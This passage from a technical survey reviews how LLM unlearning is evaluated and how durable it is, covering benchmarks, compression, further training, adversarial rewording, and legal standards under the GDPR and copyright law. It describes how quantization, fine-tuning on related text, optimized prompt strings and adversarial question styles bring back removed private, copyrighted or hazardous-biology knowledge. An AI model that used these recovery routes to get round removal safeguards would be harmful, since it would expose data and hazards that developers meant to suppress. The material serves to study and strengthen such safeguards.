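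O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. The first drops every question that three language models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868 of the 1,273. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. Instead, the evaluator measures how likely the model is to produce each answer after the question, adjusted for length.

They then tested models trained from scratch without documents flagged as hazardous biology. These models answered more of the 868 multiple-choice questions correctly than models treated with circuit breaking (RR in the list of twelve). When the options were hidden, the filtered models' accuracy fell to chance, slightly below that of the circuit-breaking models. A model that never learned the material can therefore appear to know more of it on multiple choice than a model whose processing has been disrupted.

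The way evaluators read the answer also affects the result. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares two common rules, taking the most probable letter and taking the option whose full text is most probable. The same model can appear to have the knowledge under one rule but not the other. Liao and colleagues found that reordering the options also changes WMDP results. NPO's nearly equal logits may be one reason, because if a slight preference for D decides every question, the model's accuracy is the share of questions whose correct answer is D.

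The forget texts also do not closely match the questions. *SHRED* (2026) searched the texts for any long keyword from each correct answer. It found one for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. *SHRED* concludes that a substantial share of WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget texts. To reduce accuracy to chance, a method therefore has to affect knowledge well beyond the texts it trains on. Developers want this broader effect for hazardous knowledge, but testing for it also favors methods that damage related knowledge indiscriminately.

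### Harmless questions near the hazardous topic

RMU's good balance holds only when the harmless questions are asked by themselves. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extended Dang and colleagues' trigger-word test by putting hazard-related material before ordinary MMLU questions as well as inside them. They scored only the answer to the ordinary question.

| Accuracy on harmless questions (%) | RMU | RMU+LAT | RA² |
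|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MMLU | 56.4 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| Hazard-related content inside the question | 51.5 | 46.5 | 55.7 |
| After a WMDP question | 29.4 | 24.6 | 43.0 |
| After a short hazard-related cue | 50.0 | 42.2 | 56.2 |

After a WMDP question, the RMU model's accuracy exceeded chance by only about a seventh of its usual margin. The extra question may account for some of that drop, since a longer and more confusing prompt could lower any model's accuracy. But RA², the method Ling and colleagues propose, lost much less accuracy on the same prompts.

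A written example shows the same failure. Asked which pigment makes plants green, the RMU model correctly answered chlorophyll. When the same question came after a preface mentioning biosecurity, its output was "This is a saaaa".

Ling and colleagues attribute the problem to where RMU sends the activations. A random target may lie far from anything the later layers can process, so harmless text that triggers the same shift becomes unreadable too. RA² uses targets taken from ordinary text. It keeps a collection of typical activations from the retain set, called anchors, and for a forget activation v it computes

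$$\rho(v) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(v)} \alpha_j(v)\, r_j$$

where the sum covers the k anchors r_j nearest to v, and the weights α_j add up to 1 and are larger for closer anchors. With two nearby anchors weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the target is 70 percent of one plus 30 percent of the other. Training moves the activation toward that mixture, while a separate loss keeps a higher layer's activations on retained text unchanged.

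The results support this explanation, although they come from the method's own developers. They also suggest that the comparison of twelve methods overstated how well RMU preserves utility. IFEval and GSM8K require the model to write, but their prompts are unrelated to biology.

### Utility losses that begin before unlearning

Fan and colleagues chose WMDP partly because fine-tuning a model on TOFU or MUSE before unlearning already damages it. They measured this damage with IFEval, on TOFU and the news part of MUSE, and attributed it to overfitting to the benchmark data.

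Utility losses on TOFU and WMDP therefore have different baselines. Suppose a released model follows 70 percent of instructions, the TOFU fine-tuning lowers this to 50 percent, and unlearning lowers it to 45 percent. The loss is 10 percent relative to the fine-tuned model and 36 percent relative to the released model. On WMDP the two figures would be the same, because unlearning starts from the released model.

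The benchmarks' utility scores can hide the damage from preliminary fine-tuning. MUSE measures utility on the retain set, which the model learned during that fine-tuning, so the score can rise while the model gets worse at following instructions. Dorna and colleagues measure utility relative to the fine-tuned TOFU model, so an unlearning method can get a perfect score even if the resulting model follows instructions much worse than the original release.

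## Whether the removal survives compression, further training and reworded questions

The results so far come from models that were not changed after unlearning and were mostly tested on a benchmark's own questions. People who download a model often compress it to run on cheaper hardware or train it further for their own tasks, and they word questions in their own way. Any of these changes can bring back material that the model seemed to have lost.

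### Compression

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested how quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, affects models that had unlearned the MUSE books and news articles through gradient ascent and NPO. Models unlearned with the versions that protected utility retained an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge. Quantizing these models to 4 bits raised this to 83 percent.

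| News articles | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO + retain training, uncompressed | 0.3 | 46.1 | +107.2 | 38.6 |
| NPO + retain training, 4 bits | 33.2 | 51.4 | −99.8 | 48.2 |
| Original model, 4 bits | 34.2 | 54.4 | −99.8 | 48.2 |
| Retrained model, 4 bits | 18.5 | 36.0 | −2.2 | 46.5 |

After compression, the unlearned model was almost indistinguishable from the original model compressed the same way. Compression changed the retrained model's memorization scores by at most three points, so compression doesn't create knowledge of the articles. Two more elaborate compression methods gave similar results, but compressing to 8 bits changed little.

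Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the recovery to rounding. Quantization replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where N is the number of bits and the maximum is over a block of weights. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and about 0.006 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves every weight by 0.002. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, about 2 percent of them will round to a different value at 4 bits, compared with 32 percent at 8 bits. Unlearning methods make small changes because developers use low learning rates and retain training to protect utility, so most weights round back to where they were.

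One test of this explanation is to make the changes larger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and updated only the parts of the model most involved in the forget set, a method they call SURE. On the books, NPO with retain training had a verbatim score of 0 after compression when SURE was used, compared with 66.0 without it. However, SURE lowered utility after compression from 53.2 to 43.2, and when it was used with gradient ascent, the model lost all its accuracy on a test of factual questions. Dorna and colleagues' results on TOFU also fit the explanation, since compression undid the most unlearning in models trained at a low learning rate.

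Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give a different explanation. They argue that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow valley of the forget loss, so any small disturbance pushes it out. For a disturbance δ of the weights, the loss changes by approximately

$$g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

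where g is the gradient and H measures curvature. With no gradient and a disturbance of 0.1, a curvature of 100 raises the loss by 0.5, while a curvature of 1 raises it by only 0.005. Their plots for the news articles show a much sharper valley for the forget loss than for the retain loss.

Both explanations may be partly right, but the results in the table favor rounding. A model pushed out of a valley could end up in many places, yet the models in the table almost exactly matched the compressed original.

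During unlearning, Wang, Deng and colleagues freeze most layers and simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights. When they applied this to the four protected methods on the news articles, verbatim scores after compression were 21 to 23, close to the compressed retrained model's 18.5. Utility was 32 to 39, compared with 46.5 for the retrained model and 31 to 33 for SURE.

### The same compression on hazardous knowledge

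Fan and colleagues compressed models unlearned with NPO and RMU on both the MUSE books and WMDP biology, and the results differed sharply.

| | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO: knowledge of the novels | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 |
| NPO: retained knowledge (books) | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
| RMU: knowledge of the novels | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 |
| RMU: retained knowledge (books) | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |
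| NPO: WMDP biology accuracy (%) | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| NPO: MMLU accuracy (%) | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| RMU: WMDP biology accuracy (%) | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| RMU: MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 59 | 56 |

Compression raised NPO's score on the novels from 2.10 to 30.30. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests, a model retrained without the books scored 28.9 before compression and 24.1 after, while the compressed original scored 36.8. The unlearned model therefore started far below the retrained model, which is the ideal, and ended about halfway between the two compressed models. Verbatim copying is clearer evidence that the text came back. In the same tests, compression raised the copying score of NPO with retain training from 0.4 to 66.0 on the novels, compared with 13.6 for the compressed retrained model.

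On WMDP, NPO's forgetting survived compression, and so did the damage to general ability. The MMLU score stayed at 46, but it would have risen toward the original 64 if rounding had restored the original weights. This suggests that NPO had changed the weights too much for rounding to undo. The changes may have been larger because Fan and colleagues searched learning rates on WMDP up to five times higher than the one Zhang, Wang and colleagues used on MUSE. But the models, data and other settings also differed, so this explanation for the contrast with MUSE is untested.

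After compression, the RMU model's knowledge of the novels fell by 67 percent and its retained knowledge fell by 57 percent, so the lower score on the novels mostly reflects a model that got worse at everything, not better forgetting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw the opposite with RMU on the books. Their model had no knowledge of the novels and no utility before compression, and compression brought these back to 29.3 and 41.8. The two RMU models evidently had very different settings, and neither result is much evidence about RMU in general.

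Compression can also restore personal information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested models that had unlearned facts about famous people that they had learned in pretraining. Gradient ascent lowered the score on direct questions from 76.4 to 27.6, and compression raised it to 49.3. Compression also raised the score from 25.7 to 47.3 after refusal training, but only from 36.1 to 42.7 after NPO. *DurableUn* (2026) simulated 4-bit compression of models that had been through seven unlearning methods on TOFU. GradDiff produced the most forgetting, but that forgetting was also the most fragile. Accuracy on the retained authors hardly changed.

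Several newer methods hold up better in their developers' own tests:

- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that compression raised verbatim memorization of the news articles only from 1.1 to 5.8 and left it below 1 on the novels.
- *KUDA* (2026), which changes a model's internal activations, reports that forgetting persisted at 4 and 8 bits on both MUSE and WMDP, with some loss of utility at 4 bits.
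- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) accepts the rounding explanation and proposes unlearning through small adapters.

### Further training

Fan and colleagues also trained their twelve WMDP models further, either on the biology texts the models were supposed to forget or on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics and judging a sentence's sentiment. Both weakened the unlearning, but the biology texts weakened it more.

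The better method depended on the kind of further training. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted training on the biology texts better than RMU did. After training on unrelated tasks, the order could reverse, with RMU keeping multiple-choice accuracy lower than NPO did. A developer worried about deliberate recovery of the removed knowledge would therefore choose a different method from one worried about customers fine-tuning the model for ordinary work.

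Some of the loss-based methods' resistance may come from the damage they do to general ability, because a damaged model has more to relearn before it can answer questions about biology.

Methods designed to resist recovery usually did better under both kinds of training, except for RMU+LAT, which showed no consistent improvement over RMU. NPO+IRM had an advantage on one of the unrelated tasks, the mathematics problems it had already used during unlearning.

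RMU's resistance to unrelated training may not extend to training on harmless text closer to the material it was meant to remove. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, cites an earlier experiment in which a little training on retain-set passages raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9 to 62.4 percent, close to the original model's 64.4 percent.

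### Whether recovery tests teach the answers

When accuracy rises after further training, the model may be recovering old knowledge or learning something new. Feng and colleagues argue that common tests cannot distinguish between the two.

The evidence on TOFU comes from Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented. The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the unseen questions rose significantly. The model had no old knowledge to recover, so it must have learned patterns that the questions share. An unlearned model could improve in the same way without recovering any of the removed knowledge.

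The WMDP evidence from Feng and colleagues concerns prompts rather than training. Some recovery tests place a computer-optimized string of text before each question. The researchers optimized such a string for a small Llama model that had never been through unlearning, and the model's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The string evidently added something the model could not otherwise use.

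This second demonstration shows only that a prompt can inject information, not that the prompts in earlier recovery tests did so. Feng and colleagues optimized the string on a copy of the model that had memorized the test, so the answers could enter the string in a way that an ordinary recovery test would not allow.

Apparent recovery also depended on how the model had to answer. After further training, unlearned models returned to roughly their original accuracy when scored on the most probable letter, but not when scored on the most probable full answer, particularly after NPO. With an optimized string, accuracy was 53.9 percent by letter and 26.3 percent when the model wrote its answer. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from skill at multiple choice.

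A fair relearning test would give the same further training to the unlearned model and to a model that never had the knowledge, then compare the gains. Dorna and colleagues' relearning test on TOFU does this with a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. WMDP has no such model, and training on its biology texts could easily teach some of the answers, since most answers share a keyword with those texts. Models trained from scratch on filtered data, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, would be the closest substitute.

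### Proposals for sturdier removal

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) split the forget set to reduce the risk that retraining teaches the model the test answers. They make the model unlearn the whole set, retrain it on 80 percent, and test it on the other 20 percent, which shares little information with the rest. The retraining therefore doesn't directly teach the tested facts, though the TOFU result suggests that patterns shared by the two parts could still help the model answer.

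They also offer an explanation of why forgotten knowledge returns so quickly. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along most others. Existing methods mainly change the few dominant directions, and further training on related text changes them back. In a simplified model, the share of the change that training reverses along direction k is

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

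where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If c·T is 3, a direction with variance 1 recovers by 95 percent and one with variance 0.01 by only 3 percent. Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B agree, with recovery often above 90 percent in the dominant directions.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), ignores the dominant directions when it computes the forget loss. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions. They also tested CIR, an existing technique that applies a similar filter to the gradients.

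| WMDP cybersecurity accuracy (%) | After unlearning | After further training | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | n/a | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

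The best combination held accuracy to 31.6 percent with almost no loss on MMLU, a large improvement over RMU. But MCU alone has little effect, and most of the gain with MLP Breaking comes from CIR. On biology, adding CIR to RMU only lowered accuracy after further training from 49.8 to 47.6 percent.

Xiao and colleagues tested two WMDP subjects and a set of dated historical events, but not TOFU or MUSE. The closest result on personal facts comes from Guo and colleagues' experiment on facts about athletes, where restricting the edits to the layers that look up a fact also made the fact harder to recover. Both results suggest that where a method changes the model matters at least as much as how strongly it changes it.

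### Reworded and adversarial questions

In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether adversarial questions could recover facts that had been forgotten according to the TOFU benchmark. They tested a three-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's 1 percent split, which has 40 questions about two fictional authors. A second model rewrote each question in eight adversarial styles and revised the versions that failed. A third model scored how much of the true answer each response revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

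| | Forget quality | Leaks, all styles (%) | Leaks, direct request (%) | Leaks, multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | n/a | 87.5 | n/a | n/a |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 47.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 45.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 70.0 |

By this measure, unlearning prevented only 3 to 15 leaks in every 100 attempts. Even direct requests for the facts produced leaks most of the time, so clever wording only partly explains the leaks. Forget quality does not measure what the model writes, so a model can score nearly perfectly and still give answers that contain the facts.

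The leak rates probably overstate what the models remember. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on seven. Two of the three errors were answers wrongly flagged as leaks. In one, the SimNPO model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. The judge scored this answer at 0.739, far above the threshold. The third error was a real leak that the judge missed, scoring it at 0.190.

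Gupta and colleagues also point out that the judge's scores correlate strongly (0.924) with word overlap. This is limited reassurance, because a wrong answer worded like the right one can score well on both.

The baseline is the model before unlearning. A model that never saw the authors would also guess, and the judge would count some of its guesses as leaks. Some facts are easy to guess, including the paper's main example of a leak, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Other leaks are much harder to explain as luck. The AltPO model correctly stated, in almost the exact words of the training data, that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize.

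The study shows that facts survive in all four models' answers, but not how often. It also covers only one model and two authors, and the rates could differ for real people, whose details appear in many documents.

Translating the questions into seven languages, without adversarial wording, produced leaks in only 2.95 percent of cases. The rate was 10 percent in German for every method and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Gupta and colleagues measured these leaks by word overlap, using a threshold they hadn't checked against human judgments, so the figure isn't comparable with the adversarial rates. By contrast, the Harry Potter model described earlier produced facts about the characters when asked in Russian.

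Gupta and colleagues also tested two methods that leave the weights unchanged. SPUL learns a short sequence of artificial input vectors that steers the model away from the unwanted facts. ICUL puts worked examples before the question, including one that answers the same question falsely. Anyone with the weights could leave these additions out.

| Forget quality | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split | Utility |
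|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.23 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.45 |

They conclude that SPUL and ICUL deteriorate as the forget set grows, so they left both out of the adversarial test. But forget-quality scores from splits of different sizes are not directly comparable. SPUL's scores imply a maximum gap from the reference model of about 0.22 on the smallest split and 0.14 on the largest, and ICUL's imply about 0.20 and 0.12, so both methods came closer to the reference on the largest split. SPUL's low utility is a more serious problem.

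On WMDP, Fan and colleagues tested all twelve methods with adversarial prompts. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO again held up better than RMU. Gupta and colleagues also found that NPO and SimNPO held up better than RMU on TOFU. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the loss-based methods had damaged the models' ability to write, leaving less for a prompt to draw out. Among the refusal-style methods, IDK+AP resisted the prompts almost completely, while ELM barely resisted them. Across the twelve methods, resistance to adversarial prompts was more closely associated with resistance to training on the forget texts than with resistance to unrelated training.

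## Whether one method can satisfy the law and remove hazards

Even if unlearning survives compression, further training and reworded questions, it still has to satisfy whoever asked for it. That may be a privacy regulator for personal data or a court for a novel. For hazardous knowledge, it is usually the people who decide whether a model is safe to release.

### What a privacy regulator would accept

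Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, entitles people to have a company erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. Exceptions apply, for example where keeping the data serves the public interest. The article does not mention trained models. Researchers often assume that it covers them, but in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note that this is still disputed. They think that reading the article to require deleting a whole model at one person's request would probably be too broad.

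In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that a model's weights can hold personal data, in which case the law applies to the model unless it is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from its weights and the chance of obtaining it through queries are both "insignificant" for every person in the training data. When assessing these chances, regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

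Erasing one person's data can't make a model anonymous, because the test for anonymity also covers everyone else in the training data. The EDPB's opinion lists tests that might help persuade a regulator that a model is anonymous, covering membership inference and the recitation or reconstruction of training data. It adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that test covers. Regulators may expect more testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can use. The opinion doesn't give a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

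Testing what an attacker can extract from a model differs from the researchers' ideal, which is to match a model retrained without the data. A model could pass the test without resembling the retrained one. Retraining is still easier to defend, because a developer who can show that the data were absent from training does not have to rule out attacks one by one.

It is unclear whether any regulator has accepted approximate unlearning as an answer to an erasure request. The EDPB gives unlearning a smaller role, as an extra safeguard for developers that rely on their own "legitimate interest" instead of people's consent. These developers must show that people's rights do not outweigh that interest, and they can strengthen their case by letting people report memorized data and then trying unlearning techniques on it. The EDPB warns against confusing such safeguards with what the law already requires.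 If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model. In deciding what is proportionate, they may consider whether retraining would repair the violation.

In 2019 the EU's highest court set a precedent for accepting less than removal when it let Google meet certain erasure requests by hiding search results from users in EU countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying information. Bogen and colleagues see this as the closest legal parallel to suppressing a model's output. The parallel is imperfect because a search engine points to pages that other people publish, while a model developer holds the weights itself.

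### What courts and safety teams would accept

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not the facts or ideas expressed. Courts in the United States ask whether a possible copy is "substantially similar" to the original, and Bogen and colleagues stress that no formula can settle this for every kind of work. MUSE's verbatim score is therefore closer to the legal question than its score for knowledge of the plot, but it would still miss a close imitation that shares few exact phrases.

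Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can be a copy of a copyrighted work. In November 2025, in GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics, because simple prompts could reproduce them. The ruling was open to appeal. A week earlier, in a case about an image generator, the High Court in London had held that weights that do not store the images are not an infringing copy. The disagreement matters for unlearning because, if the weights are a copy, a filter that blocks the lyrics from the model's output does not remove that copy.

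Developers' safety documents usually define hazards by what a person could do with the model's help. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Bogen and colleagues quote, rated the risk as high if a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training who wanted to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. This test does not depend on which documents the model learned from. A developer might also stay below that rating by using refusals, filters or limits on access, without removing any knowledge from the model.

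| | Closest benchmark measure | What it can miss | Is over-unlearning a failure in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Extraction and membership tests | Attacks that nobody tried | Yes, if it reveals whose data were there |
| Copyrighted text | Verbatim memorization | Imitations with few shared words | No |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP accuracy | Help that depends on what the user already knows | No |

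### The case for one method

The basic unlearning formula is the same in all three settings. The regulators' test is also closer to the safety test than the ideal of matching a model retrained without the data suggests, since both concern what someone with realistic means could extract. A method that made private facts, novels and pathogen protocols equally hard to extract might therefore serve all three purposes.

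Three methods from 2026 offer some support, each with results in two or three of the settings.

| | EvoMU | CALIBURN | Null-space projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5%: word overlap, forgotten authors | 0.96 → 0.00 | n/a | 0.97 → 0.48 |
| TOFU 5%: utility | 0.62 → 0.65 | n/a | 0.63 → 0.58 |
| Harry Potter: knowledge score | 58.3 → 7.3 | 32.1 → 2.1 | n/a |
| WMDP biology accuracy (%) | 73 → 25 | 64 → 28 | 64 → 37 |
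| MMLU accuracy after WMDP unlearning (%) | 65 → 53 | 58 → 51 | 61 → 49 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the starting models differ. The MMLU figure for null-space projection also mostly covers subjects close to the hazards.

EvoMU, a system by Batorski and Swoboda, automates the search for an unlearning loss. A language model with four billion parameters writes ten candidate losses as short programs. EvoMU trains a model with each, keeps the best, and has the language model revise them based on the results. With two rounds of revision, it tries 65 losses in 10 to 20 hours on two GPUs.

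They conclude that unlearning needs a different loss for each task. Their own formulas suggest otherwise. For TOFU's 5 percent split and for WMDP, the winning loss was

$$w\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f|x_f)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f|x_f)}\right] - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x_r)}$$

where f marks forget data, r marks retain data, and each log-probability is an average per token. The weight w was 1.2 for TOFU and 1.5 for WMDP. The original model, π_ref, is frozen, so its terms are constants and have no effect on training. What remains is GradDiff with each text's loss divided by its length, and with a retain weight λ of 1/w. Two of the other three winners are also close relatives of GradDiff.

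| | Retain weight λ | What the loss adds | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5% | 0.83 | Nothing | 7 passes |
| TOFU 10% | 0.60 at the start | The push fades as an answer becomes unlikely | 8 passes |
| MUSE news | 1.00 | No push where forget text is far likelier than retain text | 8 passes |
| MUSE books | 1.43 | λ rises to 1.86 on retain text that has become less likely | 8 passes |
| WMDP biology | 0.67 | Nothing | 300 steps |

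The search could have produced almost any formula, but it mostly found one of the oldest, with a different weight and a different amount of training. This result supports a single method more strongly than Batorski and Swoboda acknowledge.

They also reused the TOFU 5 percent loss, unchanged, on WMDP, where it left biology accuracy at 33 percent and MMLU at 62 percent. The loss tailored to WMDP lowered biology accuracy to 25 percent, which is chance, but it also lowered MMLU to 53 percent. Many developers would prefer the reused loss, because it removed about five-sixths of the model's margin above chance in biology while lowering MMLU only a quarter as much.

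The borrowed loss failed on the news articles. Privacy leakage was −99.8 percent, as if no unlearning had taken place, and verbatim memorization was 42.2. With the tailored loss, leakage was +4.4 percent, within MUSE's acceptable range, and verbatim memorization was 18.6, close to the retrained model's 20.8. Utility was 48.0, compared with 53.8. This is one of the best privacy results on that benchmark, although the model still answered far more questions about the articles than the retrained one. Batorski and Swoboda attribute the difference between the two losses' results to the length of the texts and the test for membership. But the losses are so similar that the formula alone can hardly explain it, and if anything the borrowed one should have the stronger effect. Chance or other training settings probably played a large part, so relying on either result would be risky.

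The gains over older methods are also less certain than they look. The MUSE scores for those methods match those Fan and colleagues published in 2024, so the older methods did not get a comparable search. On TOFU, a word overlap of zero is well below the retrained model's 0.39, which is a sign of over-unlearning.

**CALIBURN.** Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, use one formula for hazards and for Harry Potter. It scales each token's gradient-ascent update by a weight that depends on the token's current probability p:

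$$\text{weight} = \frac{\beta\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}}$$

With β at 2, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 1.98, one at 0.5 gets 1, and one at 0.1 gets 0.02. The push to unlearn a token is therefore strong while the model assigns it a high probability and almost disappears once that probability is low. The method needs no copy of the original model, and its main version uses no retain data.

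CALIBURN would help a company that cannot assemble a retain set. Without retain data, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on both WMDP biology and MMLU to about 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing, while CALIBURN kept MMLU at 51 percent. With its usual retain data, RMU kept MMLU at 57 percent and left biology at 32 percent, so most developers who have retain data would choose RMU.

CALIBURN's most surprising result is that it worked with very little text. Yang and colleagues replaced the novels with 132 short questions and answers, roughly 4,000 tokens in all. On an enlarged set of test questions, the knowledge score fell from 40.0 to 0.7, lower than after unlearning on the full books, and MMLU fell by only about one point. The knowledge score was 21.2 when a fixed reference model replaced the changing weight and 35.0 when each whole answer had a single weight, so weighting tokens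 separately mattered more than using a changing weight.

This suppression is impressive, but it is hard to call it deleting a book, since the book was not among the texts used for unlearning. The test also measures knowledge of the story, not whether the model can still recite a page. Yang and colleagues also did not keep the settings fixed across tasks. They tried several for each method and reported the best, and they used Zephyr-7B for hazards and a three-billion-parameter Llama model for the novels.

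**Null-space projection.** In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, the researchers try to make harm to retained knowledge geometrically difficult. They collect the model's activations on retain texts and find the directions in which those activations hardly vary from zero. Any change E to the model must act only along these directions. If N projects onto them, the method solves

$$\min_{E = EN}\; \big\|(I+E)H_F + A_F\big\|^2 + \lambda_1\|E\|^2$$

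where the columns of H_F are the activations on forget texts. A_F contains the same activations after a nudge that makes the original answers more likely, and the method pushes the model toward the exact opposite, −A_F. The λ₁ term keeps the change small. The problem has a direct solution, so the last step needs no repeated training.

Suppose activations have only two entries and every retained text has an activation along (1, 0). The method may then act only on the second entry, so it can change a forget activation of (0.8, 0.6), whose second entry is nonzero, but not one of (1, 0). In practice the protected directions are approximate, but the method can still remove less when the unwanted knowledge is more similar to what the model should keep.

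On TOFU's 5 percent split, Llama-2-7B kept most of its utility, but its forget quality was 4 × 10⁻⁸, far below the 0.05 threshold. On WMDP, the much larger Yi-34B's accuracy on biology questions fell from 75 to 45 percent, which is still well above chance, and its MMLU score fell by less than two points. The researchers used the same formula throughout, but they tuned its settings and edited different layers in different models.

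The method puts the edit in a small added module and leaves the original weights unchanged. Anyone who has both can remove the module and recover the old model. This helps a developer who wants to reverse a mistake, but a regulator who must consider direct access to the weights would probably not accept it. To prevent removal, the developer could multiply the module into the neighboring weight matrix and destroy the original matrix. The researchers say they did not aim for a formal privacy guarantee.

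A company would need one set of weights to meet all three standards at once, but none of these papers tests that. They test the unlearning of personal data on one model and of a novel or biology knowledge on another, and report the results side by side.

### One text, two tests

A single change can pass one test and fail another. In a made-up case, a virologist asks a developer to remove her thesis, which includes details of her life, from a model. The developer also wants the model to lose its knowledge of hazardous virology. Similar theses that the model was not trained on have an average loss of about 2.5 per token, give or take 0.3.

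| | Loss on her thesis | Loss on unseen theses | Membership AUC | Privacy leakage (%) | WMDP biology (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | −100 | 65 |
| Retrained without her thesis | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 65 |
| Strong unlearning, mostly on the forget texts | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | +100 | 26 |
| Strong unlearning of the whole subject | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 26 |

In the third row, the model passes the hazard test but fails the membership test, because a loss of 9 on the thesis reveals that it was in the training data. NPO has produced both parts of this pattern, but in different models. It reduced accuracy on WMDP to near chance in one and severely over-unlearned the MUSE news articles in another.

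Researchers do not always count this as a failure. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* treats a higher AUC on a membership test as better, and reports that the AUC for Phi-1.5 rose from 0.44 to 0.64 after unlearning. The paper does not report a retrained model's score, but if it were 0.5, an AUC of 0.64 would mean a leakage of +27 percent.

The last row of the table partly supports the case that one method can do both. If the model becomes equally bad at every virology thesis, her thesis no longer stands out, and both tests give the desired result. An attacker might notice that someone had suppressed virology but could not tell whose work was in the training data. However, the model loses the whole subject. A developer might accept that for a narrow hazard, but handling an ordinary deletion request the same way would produce a model that knew nothing about any obscure person. The resulting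 model would also differ from a retrained one, so it would fail the strict definition of unlearning.

### When perfect deletion is not enough

The second row of the table shows the opposite case, in which a perfect deletion leaves the hazard in place. Bogen and colleagues object more generally that a model can still work things out from the documents that remain after a deletion, and that suppressing an output does not remove the data behind it.

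For hazards, their example is a high-school chemistry course, from which someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules. A developer who wanted to prevent that by deletion would have to delete the course. A user can also paste the missing information into the prompt and have the model reason about it, or may already have a recipe and need only one harmless-looking detail explained.

The same problem affects privacy and copyright. A model retrained without one woman's records could still infer her state of health if the user supplied her age and address and the training data covered many similar people. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still produce images that closely resemble Mickey Mouse because its training data includes people's holiday photographs of him.

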